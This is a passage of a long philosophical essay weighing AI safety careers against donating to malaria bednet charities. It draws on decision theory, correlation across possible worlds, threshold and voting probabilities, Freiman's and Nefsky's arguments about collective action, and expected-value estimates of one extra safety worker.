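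The group has to be large enough, though. Greene and Levinstein describe Jimmy, who is deciding whether to buy a can of cola from a company whose mine makes people sick. Only a large boycott would close the mine. On their theory, which combines FDT with a concern for good consequences, Jimmy should refuse the cola if enough people reason as he does, and buy it if very few do.

Unlike donors in separate worlds, donors in the same world can use up one another's opportunities, so correlation can also make their giving less valuable. A thousand people who each give $50,000 a year provide $50 million, well short of the $1 billion or more a year that full coverage with nets would cost in 20 key countries. Twenty thousand such donors could pay for all of it, and further donations would have to go to something else.

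### Adding the open worlds

Correlation can also change the ranking by adding open worlds that a person had left out. Suppose a woman is certain that her own world is fixed. If she considers only that world, safety work saves nobody and giving saves 490 people.

Suppose that a thousand people in other worlds always choose as she does, and that 100 of them live in open worlds. If they all work on safety, they save 100 × 8,000 = 800,000 lives in expectation. If they all give, they and she save about 490,000. Safety work is then 1.6 times as good, the same ratio that someone with a 10% credence in open worlds gets by plain averaging.

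Real correlations would be much weaker. If her choosing safety work makes each of the others only 1% more likely to choose it, their extra safety work saves 8,000 lives. The donations they no longer make would have saved 4,900, and hers another 490, so safety work is still better. At 0.1%, the extra safety work saves 800 lives and the lost donations, including hers, would have saved 980, so she should donate.

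Each of the others who switches from giving to safety adds 310 lives on average, while her own switch loses 490. Safety is therefore the better choice only if her switching means that at least about 1.6 others switch too, in expectation. This condition is easy to meet in a large enough universe. But if fewer than about 6% of the others live in open worlds, each switch loses lives on average, and the more people choose as she does, the stronger her reason to give.

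### The Evidentialist's Wager

Most philosophers who work on decision theory prefer CDT, under which none of these other people count. But *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that even an altruist who is nearly sure of CDT should usually act as EDT recommends.

Their example is Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. The $1,000 becomes one dose of a cure that will save one life, and the $1 million becomes ten doses. On CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking one. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then on EDT taking one box is better by

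(0.99 × 10) − (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11) = 8.8 lives.

Suppose someone has 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT, and weighs each theory's verdict by her credence in it. Taking both boxes gains 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives, and taking one gains only 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, so she should take both. But suppose other people face the same problem, and her taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to do so. Each of them then adds 1% of 8.8 lives, or 0.088, to the stakes on EDT before weighting. With 1,025 such people, those stakes reach 99 lives, or 0.99 after weighting, and the two options are equally good. With any more people, she should take one box.

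The same method applies to the woman who is certain her own world is fixed. On CDT, switching to safety work loses 490 lives. On EDT, it gains 310 lives for each person her choice brings with it, minus the same 490. If she has 1% credence in EDT, she should switch only if her choice brings at least roughly 160 others with it. If she were certain of EDT, 1.6 would be enough.

MacAskill and colleagues expect there to be enough correlated people partly because so many people may live in the future. They cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10<sup>16</sup> more lives. But those future people would include few correlated safety workers, since a person can only choose to work on preventing an AI catastrophe before it has happened or been averted. The correlated safety workers would have to live elsewhere in a large universe.

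The wager also assumes that a person should hedge between decision theories, which MacAskill and colleagues call an open question. If she is unsure which theory is right, she may be equally unsure how to hedge, then how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. Hedging also raises the stakes without settling which career is better, because the wager supports bednets if too few of the correlated people live in open worlds.

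### Who needs the reply

Someone who is unsure whether the outcome in her world is still open doesn't need correlation to justify safety work, because her expected value calculation already includes worlds where it is open. If the people who choose as she does have similar evidence, and each person's work adds its own value to the total, then counting their choices multiplies the value of safety work and of the alternative by the same factor, which doesn't change which option ranks higher.

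The reply is therefore for someone convinced that her world is fixed, but whatever convinced her may make her different from people in open worlds. Oesterheld points out that if people do something only for a particular reason, their choice is no evidence about people who don't have that reason. If she keeps working on safety despite being convinced that it is useless in her world, her choice is mainly evidence about other people who are also convinced.

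Suppose that 10% of worlds are open, and that some sign of doom or safety convinces 99% of people in fixed worlds that their world is fixed, but only 1% of people in open worlds. Out of 1,000 people, 891 are then convinced correctly and one mistakenly. If all 892 choose alike, safety work saves 8,000 lives in expectation and giving saves about 437,000, so they should give even though their decisions match perfectly.

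Knowing too much can also weaken correlation, which Oesterheld sums up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In his version of the donation game, a player is about to post her decision to cooperate when a postal worker, who is almost never wrong, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs.

He thinks she should cooperate anyway, because she would have committed to cooperating before she heard the prediction. Decision theories that work this way are called *updateless*. Could a safety worker similarly commit to continuing, whatever she later learns about her own world?

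She could make that commitment, but it would be a poor one. If all 1,000 people work on safety regardless, they save 800,000 lives in expectation. If those who become convinced that their world is fixed switch to giving and the rest work on safety, they save about 1.23 million. Oesterheld gives the ordinary example of someone who bites into an apple and finds it foul. She would have committed in advance to throwing a foul apple away, and it seems that people should likewise commit in advance to acting on evidence that their world is fixed.

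### Physical and logical risk

The reply also depends on why the outcome is fixed. Suppose one machine will destroy humanity in every quantum branch if the trillionth digit of pi is even. A second machine tosses a quantum coin in each branch and destroys humanity there if the coin lands tails. Someone who doesn't know the digit would give humanity a 50% chance of surviving either machine. But the second machine will leave survivors in half the branches, while the first will leave them in all branches or none.

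The coin is a *physical risk*, meaning it can turn out differently in different branches. A nuclear war or a natural pandemic may be one too. The digit is a *logical risk*, because it depends on a mathematical fact that is the same everywhere.

If the difficulty of AI safety is a fact of mathematics, it too is the same in every real world. A person who believes that no civilization could solve alignment, or that it is so easy that every civilization solves it, cannot appeal to people in open worlds, because if she is right there are none. Under plain averaging, she can still give some weight to each possibility as long as she is unsure of the mathematics, including possibilities that are true in no real world.

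Open worlds may still exist if alignment is merely too hard for *our* civilization. They would have to differ from ours in other ways, such as how soon governments acted, how many people worked on the problem, or how long they had before advanced AI arrived. Soares expected failures to be correlated across branches, which suggests he thought such differences would rarely be enough.

Logical risk also limits how far a person can rely on large numbers. Suppose a billion people choose as she does, a tenth of them live in open worlds, and each of those lowers the risk in her own world by 1 in a million. If their results are independent, they will almost certainly save about 100 worlds in total. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that alignment is impossible everywhere, and that otherwise a fifth of them live in open worlds. The expected number of worlds saved is still 100, but there is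 a 50% chance that their work saves none.

### The child and the fireman

Matolcsi's charge of inconsistency stems from his plan for trading with AIs. He had argued that if we resolve to give up resources to rescue people in other branches, that is evidence that luckier civilizations will do the same for us, so our decision helps save us.

Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says she would do the same if she were big and strong. The child and the fireman may share a little of their reasoning, but "vanishingly little of the credit goes to the child". He later said he had meant this more or less as a *reductio ad absurdum*, and that the comparison would have been closer if the fireman had been rescuing the child. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, thought the child deserved no credit.

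Matolcsi replied that if Soares gives so little weight to correlation there, he can't rely on it to justify his career. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers from a distant and wiser civilization, but rejected it for genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions he expected to match ours fairly closely.

Aomame deserves no credit for her twin's cooperation, but on EDT and FDT she should still take it into account. The right test is therefore probably how closely the decisions match, not who deserves credit, and the two cases differ on that test. The child is not facing the fireman's choice, and she gives up nothing by saying what she would do. Two researchers in different worlds, however, may both be choosing a career now, with similar abilities and similar evidence. Soares could therefore think that correlation matters for careers but hardly at all for rescue by strangers.

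But one of his objections to the trade also applies to careers. He pointed out that branches that split more recently have more similar people in them, but are also more likely to share the same fate. If a researcher's world is already fixed, so are nearly all the branches that split off from it this morning, where her closest copies live. The worlds whose outcomes are still open probably split off earlier or were never connected to hers, and the people in them are less like her.

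A researcher's counterparts in other worlds may still reason as she does. Oesterheld notes that it makes no difference to the donation game if one player's letter is in Times New Roman and another's is in Arial. Similarly, living under a different government need not change how a researcher chooses her career, unless her government is what convinces her that her world's outcome is fixed.

Soares never used the reply that Matolcsi thought he had ruled out. Soares justified his work by the chance that our own world depends on it, which does not require anyone in another world to choose as he did.

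## When the efforts of other people already settle the outcome

Hundreds of children are drowning in an enormous lake. The community is building a fence to keep children away from the water, and a newcomer offers to help. If she joins the builders, she will make no real difference, because they will have either enough people without her or too few even with her. If she works as a lifeguard instead, she will save several children.

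The case comes from Christopher Freiman's *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025). Freiman thinks it would be wrong for her to build the fence. His argument supports bednets with only two premises: other people's efforts already settle whether the large project succeeds, and the newcomer could save someone by doing something else. It doesn't rely on quantum branches or any other view about physics.

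Freiman writes about politics, not AI, and is defending effective altruism, the view that whatever people devote to helping others should go where it does the most good. He compares working for large political changes to building the fence, and earning money for the Against Malaria Foundation to being a lifeguard. In another example, Harriet is a heart surgeon who operates for free. If a patient would die while she studied the candidates and voted, she should operate.

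The philosopher Brian Leiter, whom Freiman quotes, objects to considering only what one person can change. Effective altruists tell him that one person can do very little to transform an unjust system, while buying bed nets has a clear effect. Leiter replies that this reasoning "guarantees that the existing socio-economic system will remain untouched". He thinks that if effective altruists all put their money and time into political change, they could do far more good than their charity does.

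Freiman answers that if hardly anyone has joined a revolution, one more person will not make it succeed, and if plenty of people have joined, it will succeed without her. He concedes in a note that she might have good reason to join if a tipping point were near, but he thinks people are rarely in that position.

The two possibilities at the lake are like a world already set to end badly and one already set to end well. Freiman rules out the case in between, where the fence is exactly one builder short. A real volunteer would have to estimate how likely that case is.

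### The chance that one vote decides an election

Elections are a good place to practice such estimates, because everyone knows exactly where the threshold is. Suppose a million other people will vote, and each independently has a 51% chance of choosing the first of two candidates. One more voter can decide the result only if the others tie. The probability of a tie is the number of ways to pick 500,000 voters out of a million, multiplied by the probability of each:

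C(1,000,000, 500,000) × 0.51<sup>500,000</sup> × 0.49<sup>500,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>-90</sup>.

The chance of a tie is so small because chance differences between voters mostly cancel out in a large electorate. The first candidate can expect 510,000 votes, with a standard deviation of only 500. A tie would require a result 20 standard deviations below that expected total.

But nobody knows the electorate's leaning so precisely. Suppose the extra voter thinks it could be anything from 40% to 60%, with every value equally likely. The first candidate's total is then about equally likely to be any number from 400,000 to 600,000. One of those 200,000 totals is a tie, so the probability of a tie is about 1 in 200,000, or 5 in a million.

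Nearly all of that probability comes from leanings within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%. The voter thinks there is only a 1% chance that the leaning is that close. If it is, the chance of a tie is roughly 1 in 2,000, and otherwise her vote is almost certainly useless. She is much like someone who is 99% confident that she lives in a fixed world.

| What she believes about the leaning | Probability of a tie |
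|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Exactly 51% | 1 in 10<sup>90</sup> |
| Anywhere from 50.5% to 51.5% | 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Anywhere from 49% to 53% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Anywhere from 40% to 60% | 1 in 200,000 |

Her best estimate is 51% in three of these rows, yet the probability of a tie differs enormously between them. It depends mostly on whether the range she considers possible includes 50%. Once it does, doubling the range's width only halves that probability.

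A small probability of deciding an election can still be a good reason to vote. Gelman (2009), in *"Rationality" does not imply "self-interested"*, discusses a voter whose chance is 1 in 10 million. Gelman, Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan compare her vote to a lottery ticket whose prize would go to hundreds of millions of people. The ticket may be worth the trip to the polls if she cares about everyone the government affects, though it hardly would be if she cared only about herself.

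Suppose Harriet thinks the better candidate would save 100,000 lives. Her vote then saves a hundredth of a life in expectation, about as much as donating $41 for bed nets in the Congo. That makes voting a good use of an hour for someone who would otherwise earn and donate $30 in that time, but not for Harriet, who could save a whole life.

The same calculation can change the answer at the lake. Suppose the fence takes 100 builders and would save 600 children. The newcomer thinks the number of other builders is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 149. There is a 1% chance that exactly 99 others turn up, so she saves six children in expectation by joining them. If she would save three as a lifeguard, she should build the fence, even though she is 99% sure that her help will make no difference to whether it gets built. But if she can see 140 people already building, she should be a lifeguard.

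Freiman can accept all of this. He says that people should promote a political reform when that is the most good they can do, and he suggests funding for pandemic prevention as a promising example because so few people work on it. His argument therefore gives a safety worker reason to choose bednets only if she has good grounds to think she is far from the threshold.

### Thresholds and buffers

Some philosophers have argued that a person doesn't need to know where the threshold is. Shelly Kagan makes this argument about buying a chicken, in a passage that Mark Budolfson quotes in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018). A shop may not respond to a single purchase, but there must be some number T such that every T-th purchase leads it to order another T chickens. The buyer doesn't know T, but her purchase has a 1 in T chance of triggering the order, so its expected effect is

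(1/T) × T = 1 chicken.

The same reasoning applies to bednets that come in large batches.

Budolfson objects that people often know they are far from a threshold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and his neighbor burns the rest. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next one. By Kagan's reasoning, buying a shirt should cause Richard to print about one more, but a customer who knows his sales history can tell that it almost certainly won't change how many he prints.

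Suppose Richard's sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt, so that one more purchase triggers the larger print run, is about 1 in 80 billion. Each purchase adds only 0.00000006 shirts to expected production, because the shirt almost always comes from stock that would otherwise go unsold.

Budolfson thinks meat production has similar buffers. Shops already throw out some meat or sell it for dog food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mainly on how much land and money they have. The buffers don't need to be large as long as they are reliable. The voter who is certain the electorate leans 51% to one side faces a reliable buffer of 10,000 votes, although Budolfson notes that real voters may not have such good information.

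The customer's expected effect depends heavily on how sure she is about the buffer. Suppose she has 1% credence that the bell curve is wrong and that, if it is, sales this month are equally likely to be anything from 10,000 to 30,000. The chance that she triggers the larger run is then about 1 in 2 million, and her expected effect is 0.0025 shirts. That is 1/400 of what Kagan's reasoning gives, but about 40,000 times her expected effect under the bell curve alone. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that she has misunderstood Richard's business.

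A safety worker has no sales records, so it is hard to see how she could be 99% sure of a wide buffer. But she cannot assume Kagan's average either. A shop that reorders chickens repeatedly has many thresholds, and one is always fairly near, but whether humanity avoids an AI catastrophe may depend on a single threshold, which could be far off in either direction.

If a buffer is large enough that one person's action makes no difference, a group's action may make no difference either. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the best reasons for thinking an individual shouldn't bother usually apply equally to the group. If 500 extra people each buy one of Richard's shirts, he will almost certainly print no more than usual, so the group is as ineffective as any one of them.

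If 3,000 extra people buy shirts, however, average sales rise to 18,000. The next customer has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of triggering the larger run and adds four shirts in expectation, which is more than Kagan's average. A person therefore cannot assume that a large group will act while the buffer protecting the outcome stays the same size. If thousands of other people take up AI safety, they may bring the next person closer to the threshold, or they may pass it by so much that her help isn't needed.

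Budolfson also points out that if we judge people only by the expected effects of their actions, a factory farm could make it morally acceptable to buy its meat by breeding and wasting more animals, since a bigger surplus would leave each customer with less influence. Yet most people would say the extra cruelty gives customers more reason not to buy the meat. Consequences like this have led some philosophers to look for a reason to contribute that doesn't depend on the chance of changing the outcome.

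### Contributing without tipping anything

Derek Parfit described the best-known case, which James Fanciullo retells in *What Is the Point of Helping?*. Ten thousand wounded people lie thirsty in a desert, and ten thousand others each have a pint of water. If these others pour their pints into a cart, someone will drive it to the wounded and share the water equally among them. Each pint adds one ten-thousandth of a pint to each wounded person's share, too little to notice. But if everyone contributes, each wounded person gets a full pint.

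It seems obvious that people should pour in their water. Parfit explained this in 1984 by arguing that an act can be right because it belongs to a set of acts that together help people, even if it doesn't noticeably help anyone by itself. He later withdrew this claim.

The desert differs from AI safety in one respect. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes the philosopher Julia Nefsky's distinction between acts with a tiny chance of making a difference, such as voting, and acts that could make only a tiny difference. Contributing a pint of water is an act of the second kind. Work to prevent human extinction is mostly of the first kind, because if one more career does tip the outcome, the difference will be obvious.

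Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that a person can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Her example is people planning to vote for Hillary Clinton. Most of them did not think one ballot would decide the result, but they thought, rightly in Nefsky's view, that voting did something towards getting Clinton into the White House.

She doesn't count every causal contribution as help, though. In one of her examples, a driver has paid a parking meter until six o'clock, after which parking is free. The driver adds more money anyway. When the police come by they see a time later than six on the meter and write no ticket, so the extra money is part of the cause. But it is superfluous, because the driver was never going to get a ticket for lack of money in the meter. According to Fanciullo, Nefsky's view is that an act that could be part of the cause of an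 outcome helps only if, when the person acts:

1. the outcome may still happen;
2. it may still fail to happen; and
3. it may fail at least partly because too few people have acted in that way.

These conditions matter for the objection about bednets. If AI systems are going to be safe by default, or if no amount of research could make them safe, then a catastrophe cannot depend on a shortage of safety workers. One more worker is like the extra money in the meter. So if someone is certain that her world is fixed in this way, Nefsky's view gives her no reason to work on AI safety.

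Someone who is merely unsure can satisfy the conditions, at least if "may" means "may, for all anyone can tell" (if it meant "physically can", nobody in a deterministic world could help with anything). But she can then also calculate the expected value of her work and compare it with that of bednets. She can't make that comparison using Nefsky's conditions alone, because they are the same whether the chance that the project fails for lack of people is 50% or one in a million.

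Fanciullo doubts that the conditions are right even in the desert. He imagines a machine that will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none, and a person standing beside it with the last pint. All three conditions seem to hold, since the wounded may go thirsty for lack of water. But her pint seems pointless, because nobody will notice it if the machine works, and it will relieve nobody if the machine fails.

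Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so if the wounded went thirsty, a shortage of *acts* would not be the reason. Fanciullo then replaces the single machine with 9,999 machines, each as likely to add a pint as each original volunteer was. The last person's water would have the same effect as it did when the others were people. Fanciullo finds it hard to believe that she had a good reason to add it when the others were people but has none when they are machines.

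Julia Maskivker thinks people have a duty to support beneficial collective projects, above all by voting well, even when their own contribution makes little or no difference. Freiman objects that people can also contribute to such a project by giving to bednet charities, since preventing malaria is a collective project too. Maskivker replies that governments affect more lives than charities do, and a safety worker could likewise say that preventing extinction matters more than preventing malaria.

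Freiman thinks a project's importance is not enough reason to join it. Suppose the fence already has all the builders it needs and will be finished on Tuesday. Someone who joined them would only let another builder take a longer lunch break, but as a lifeguard the same person would save a child. The fence is the more important project, but it still seems wrong to leave the child in the water.

In this example, the newcomer's effect depends on what the other builder does with the time she frees, just as the effect of a small donation depends on what a billionaire does with the money it frees. If the other builder uses that time to work as a lifeguard, the newcomer has saved about as many children as she would have by doing so herself.

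### Whether a reason to vote is a reason to choose a career

Matt MacDermott, the commenter who compared alignment work to voting, didn't say which reasons for voting would carry over. They don't all apply equally well to a career.

A 40-year career contains about 80,000 hours of work. If voting takes an hour, a career in AI safety takes about 80,000 times as long, and someone who would otherwise have given $50,000 a year to bednet charities forgoes saving about 490 lives. The chance of making a difference can be proportionally larger, because a researcher who works for 40 years has more opportunities to find something important than one who works for an hour. Under EDT, the case for the career can also be stronger than the case for voting, if a person's choice is evidence that many others will devote their careers to the same work.

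Other reasons for voting do not grow in this way. Nefsky mentions that people who admit their vote won't decide anything often say that it expresses support for a candidate, or that voting is their duty as citizens. Someone could express support for AI safety in an afternoon by signing an open letter, so it is hard to see why she should spend an 80,000-hour career on it for the same reason.

Nefsky's own account of the duty to help also gives people a lot of discretion over how they fulfil it. She thinks people must avoid flying and driving often enough to help limit climate change, but need not avoid any particular trip. By analogy, a person who thinks AI is dangerous might have a duty to do something about it over the course of her life. She could fulfil that duty by writing to a legislator from time to time, and still spend her career earning money to donate for bednets.

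### Many small contributions

In 2026, a commenter on LessWrong made another argument from large numbers while discussing whether working on AI safety is a *Pascal's mugging*. In a Pascal's mugging, a tiny probability of an enormous benefit seems to demand a sacrifice that most people find absurd. The commenter imagined an altruist who could take a vast number of actions. Each has only a minute chance of doing any good, but together they are sure to do good that far outweighs the sacrifice they require. If she refuses each action because its chance is so small, she refuses them all and loses a benefit she could have been certain of.

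The same may be true of careers. If each of 10,000 careers lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point. Many people who would ignore a 1 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe would not ignore a 1 in 100 chance.

But as with the thousand correlated people, adding up the careers doesn't change how they compare with bednets. The argument helps someone who accepts the figure of 1 in a million but is uneasy about acting on it, though it gives her no evidence that the figure is correct. If facts that no research can change fix the outcome, neither one career nor 10,000 will affect it.

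The total can also be a poor guide to how much the next person would add. Suppose the first 10,000 safety careers lower the risk by ten percentage points, because they are spent on the most promising work, and the next 10,000 lower it by only one point. The average career lowers the risk by 5.5 in a million, but someone joining the second group should expect to lower it by about 1 in a million. If a third group would add nothing, its members should do something else, however much the first two groups have achieved.

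The commenter granted that there is some difference between what humanity as a whole should devote to AI safety and what each individual should do. Freiman and Leiter disagree about that difference.

### What a group should do and what the next person should do

A natural complaint about Freiman's reasoning is that if everyone followed it, nobody would build the fence. Freiman replies that we would all starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon instead of a farmer, but that this is no objection to becoming a neurosurgeon.

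This is a good reply when people can see what others are doing and the value of each extra person changes gradually. If too many farmers leave, food becomes scarce and an additional farmer does more good, so someone trying to do the most good will go back to farming. Similarly, if a project already has too many people, it is better for both the group and the next person if she goes elsewhere.

The reply is weaker when a project achieves nothing until many more people join. If nobody is building the fence, the first volunteer to start would achieve nothing, and so would the second. Each volunteer may then have good reason to stay at the lifeguard's post, even though they would save more children if they all built the fence.

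Freiman discusses Alexander Dietz's example of two donors. Each can either give to GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers, and lift one person out of poverty, or give to a group campaigning to relax immigration restrictions. The campaign will succeed and enrich millions of people in poverty if both donors fund it, but it will fail if only one does. Dietz concludes that the two donors have an obligation as a group to fund the campaign.

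Freiman says that each donor will be inclined towards GiveDirectly unless she has some assurance that the other will fund the campaign. But she needs very little assurance when the stakes are this high. If the campaign would help a million people, funding it is better in expectation as long as there is more than a 1 in a million chance that the other donor will fund it too. So an altruist who considers only her own expected effect would choose the campaign unless she was almost certain that the other donor wouldn't.

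In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Antonin Broi discusses a version in which the payoffs are closer. Alice and Bob each choose A or B. The result is worth 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing B is stable because neither can improve the result by switching alone, even though both choosing A would be twice as good. If q is the probability that Bob chooses A, Alice's expected value is 2q from A and 1 − q from B, so she should choose A if q is more than one third.

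Dietz suggests that people in such situations should think of themselves as members of a team and do their part in the best plan for the group. Broi doubts that this adds anything. Alice shouldn't rely on Bob to choose A unless she has reason to expect him to think in the same way. If she does, she already knows that he will probably choose A, so choosing A is also the best thing she can do as an individual.

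Broi also notes that real people can usually talk to each other. Reaching out to possible partners has its own expected value. This also partly answers Leiter. Someone who considers only the difference she makes can weigh bednets against persuading others to join a campaign, not just against adding herself to a hopeless one. Leiter himself suggests that people spend their time helping others to organize.

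Broi doubts that many real projects are useless until everyone joins. Dietz had suggested that funding Clinton's 2016 campaign might be one. Broi replies that the donors couldn't know whether their money was necessary or sufficient for Clinton to win, so each should have expected a gift to raise her chance of winning slightly. Several gifts would then raise it by roughly several times as much as one. A safety worker who doesn't know how much research is needed is in a similar position.

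If the threshold is known, a person deciding whether to join needs to estimate how likely she is to complete the group. In the earlier example, 1,000 safety careers together lower the risk by 1 in 1,000, but 999 achieve nothing. The group would save eight million lives in expectation, and each member could instead save 490 by donating. She should therefore join if the chance that exactly 999 others will join is more than about 1 in 16,000. If she thinks the number of others is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000, that chance is about 1 in 10,000, so she should join. If she is sure that fewer than 900 others will join, she should keep giving to bednet charities, even though the group as a whole should do safety work.

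Freiman suggests that donors could get around this problem with a dominant assurance contract. Each donor pledges $5,000 to the immigration campaign. If the pledges reach $10 million, the campaign gets the money. If they don't, each donor gets the $5,000 back plus a $200 bonus, and can give it all to GiveDirectly. A donor who expects the drive to fail should still pledge, because she will end up with more to give away.

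The thousand safety workers could make a similar agreement. Each would promise to change careers once 999 others had made the same promise, and would keep earning and donating until then. If only 600 people signed, none of them would have to change careers, and they would all still be funding bednets.

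## How much one more worker changes the odds of an AI catastrophe

A career in AI safety has to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 16 million to match a career of giving to bednet charities. Nobody can measure whether it does, because detecting an effect of even a few in a million would require watching tens of billions of civilizations build advanced AI, some with an extra safety worker and some without. Anyone who wants a number has to model how effort turns into safety and guess the inputs.

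### Where effort has the most effect

One model comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The project's head, Mr. Topaz, has no interest in security. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, because she thinks raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

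Coral answers that effort usually multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success start at 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1. As a percentage, the chance of success then goes "from 0.0% to 0.0%". Coral would think differently about a project with a 15% chance, because multiplying its odds by five would raise the chance to 47%.

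In general, if P is the probability of success and a career multiplies the odds by 1 + k, where k is very small, then

increase in the probability of success ≈ k × P × (1 − P).

The product P × (1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at 50% as at either extreme. The table assumes, for illustration, that a career multiplies the odds by 1.00001.

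| Probability of success without her | Increase from her career | Multiple of the break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 400,000 | 41 |
| 15% or 85% | 1 in 780,000 | 21 |
| 1% or 99% | 1 in 10 million | 1.6 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 1 in 100 million | 0.16 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.00016 |

On these figures, a safety career does more good than bednets if the probability of success is between about 0.6% and 99.4%. A pessimist would have to put that probability below about 0.6% before the shape of the curve alone gave her a reason to switch.

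Rounding to "0.0%" can also mislead. If the odds against success are a million to one, improving them fivefold adds 4 in a million to the probability of success. That is worthless for Amber's drones, but if eight billion lives were at stake, it would save 32,000 of them in expectation, about as many as 65 careers of giving would save. However, a single safety worker at the bottom of the curve is very unlikely to improve humanity's odds fivefold.

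The factor of 25 depends on the assumed shape of a person's uncertainty. Suppose humanity succeeds if the quality of its safety work passes some unknown threshold, and a person's beliefs about the threshold follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. Equal improvements in quality then multiply the odds of success by the same factor. With an ordinary bell curve, the effect at 50% is 15 times the effect at 1%. If every threshold within some range is equally likely, the effect is the same throughout the range.

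The formula also overstates how much good a career does for someone like Bea, whose 50% is an average of two extremes. If the odds are either a million to one for success or a million to one against, her career does 1/250,000 as much good as the formula gives for a P of 50%.

*Success without dignity* argues that humanity is probably somewhere in the middle, where things could go many different ways and "marginal effort is most valuable". It assumes by default that luck could be enough to avoid an AI takeover, and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. That seems a fair starting point, but it only helps estimate P. The value of a career depends just as much on k, which the curve doesn't help estimate.

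### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew the possible difficulty of alignment as a spectrum with five levels. One level is as hard as the Apollo program, and the hardest is impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that uncertainty about where alignment falls on this spectrum explains much of the disagreement among experts. It adds that Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money, which the world could afford to spend again. If alignment is impossible, the only sensible course is to enforce a pause, so someone working on policy might still achieve something when a technical researcher could not.

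Uncertainty this wide leads to a simple rule. Suppose each doubling of the required effort is equally likely: the problem is as likely to need between 1,000 and 2,000 careers as between 2,000 and 4,000. Then each doubling of the field buys the same reduction in risk. If that reduction is r and the field has N workers, one more worker lowers the risk by

r × log₂((N + 1)/N) ≈ 1.44 × r/N.

If 2,000 people work on AI safety and each doubling of that number lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, one more worker lowers it by about 7 in a million, nearly 120 times the break-even probability. The one-point figure is an assumption. It would follow if a person thought the work needed to prevent a catastrophe was equally likely to fall in any of 100 doublings, from one career to about 10<sup>30</sup>. It would also follow if she thought effort had only a 10% chance of making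 any difference and spread that chance evenly over ten doublings.

The number of workers is a little easier to find. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a post by a first-year university student choosing a career, cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people at 113 organizations. Roughly 600 of them did technical work, and that group was growing by about 21% a year. If the whole field has grown at that rate since then, it now has about 1,400 people, and one more worker lowers the risk by 10 in a million. But the count probably misses people who do safety work at other organizations. If the true number is 5,000, the reduction is 3 in a million.

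Today's headcount may be the wrong number to divide by. If the outcome depends on all the work people do before it is settled, a person who joins now should divide by the size the field will eventually reach, adjusted for how long each person works. Twenty thousand full careers would reduce her effect to 0.7 in a million, still 12 times the break-even probability. About 240,000 careers would reduce it to the break-even point.

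The next worker again adds less than the average one. A field that has grown from one worker to 2,000 has doubled about 11 times, so if each doubling lowers the risk by one percentage point, the field lowers it by 11 points in total. That averages 55 in a million per worker, nearly eight times what the next one adds.

The 11 points also help check the assumption. Someone who doubts that the present field will lower the risk by anywhere near that much should use a smaller r. With 2,000 workers, the two careers are equal when each doubling lowers the risk by a little under 0.01 points, so r can be much smaller than assumed before bednets become the better choice. But the true figure could be even lower, or zero.

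### One estimate and its inputs

The student wanted a deliberately low estimate, to compare safety research with starting a business and giving the profits away. The student could find only one earlier attempt, Jordan Taylor's from 2022, which was more optimistic and counted many more future people. The inputs to the new estimate were these:

- The probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
- Each doubling of cumulative research cuts that risk by 5% of its current level. The student took this from a commenter's suggestion of 5% to 10%, and said that nobody had measured it.
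- Advanced AI arrives around 2033, so someone who graduates in 2029 has only 3.6 years in which to help.
- A new researcher produces 0.3 times the average output at first and 0.7 times the average after two years. The 3.6 years therefore count as about 1.7 years of average work, out of some 15,000 for the whole field.
- Only 30% of what she does is work that nobody else would have done.
- A catastrophe would cost about 90 billion lives. This includes future generations, with a deduction for other ways humanity might die out and for the chance that it recovers.

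By this estimate, her career would do as much good as spending $13.6 million on saving lives at $4,000 each. That is 3,400 lives out of 90 billion, which implies that she lowers the risk by about 1 in 26 million. The listed inputs multiply out to about half that reduction.

Both figures are below 1 in 16 million, but that threshold assumes 40 years of giving, and this safety career lasts less than four. The student calculated that a donor would have to give $5.1 million a year for the length of that career to do as much good. Most of that good would go to people not yet born. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted, the required donation falls to about $450,000 a year, which is still nine times the $50,000 a year assumed for the bednet donor. Correcting the multiplication would reduce it to between four and five times the bednet donor's amount.

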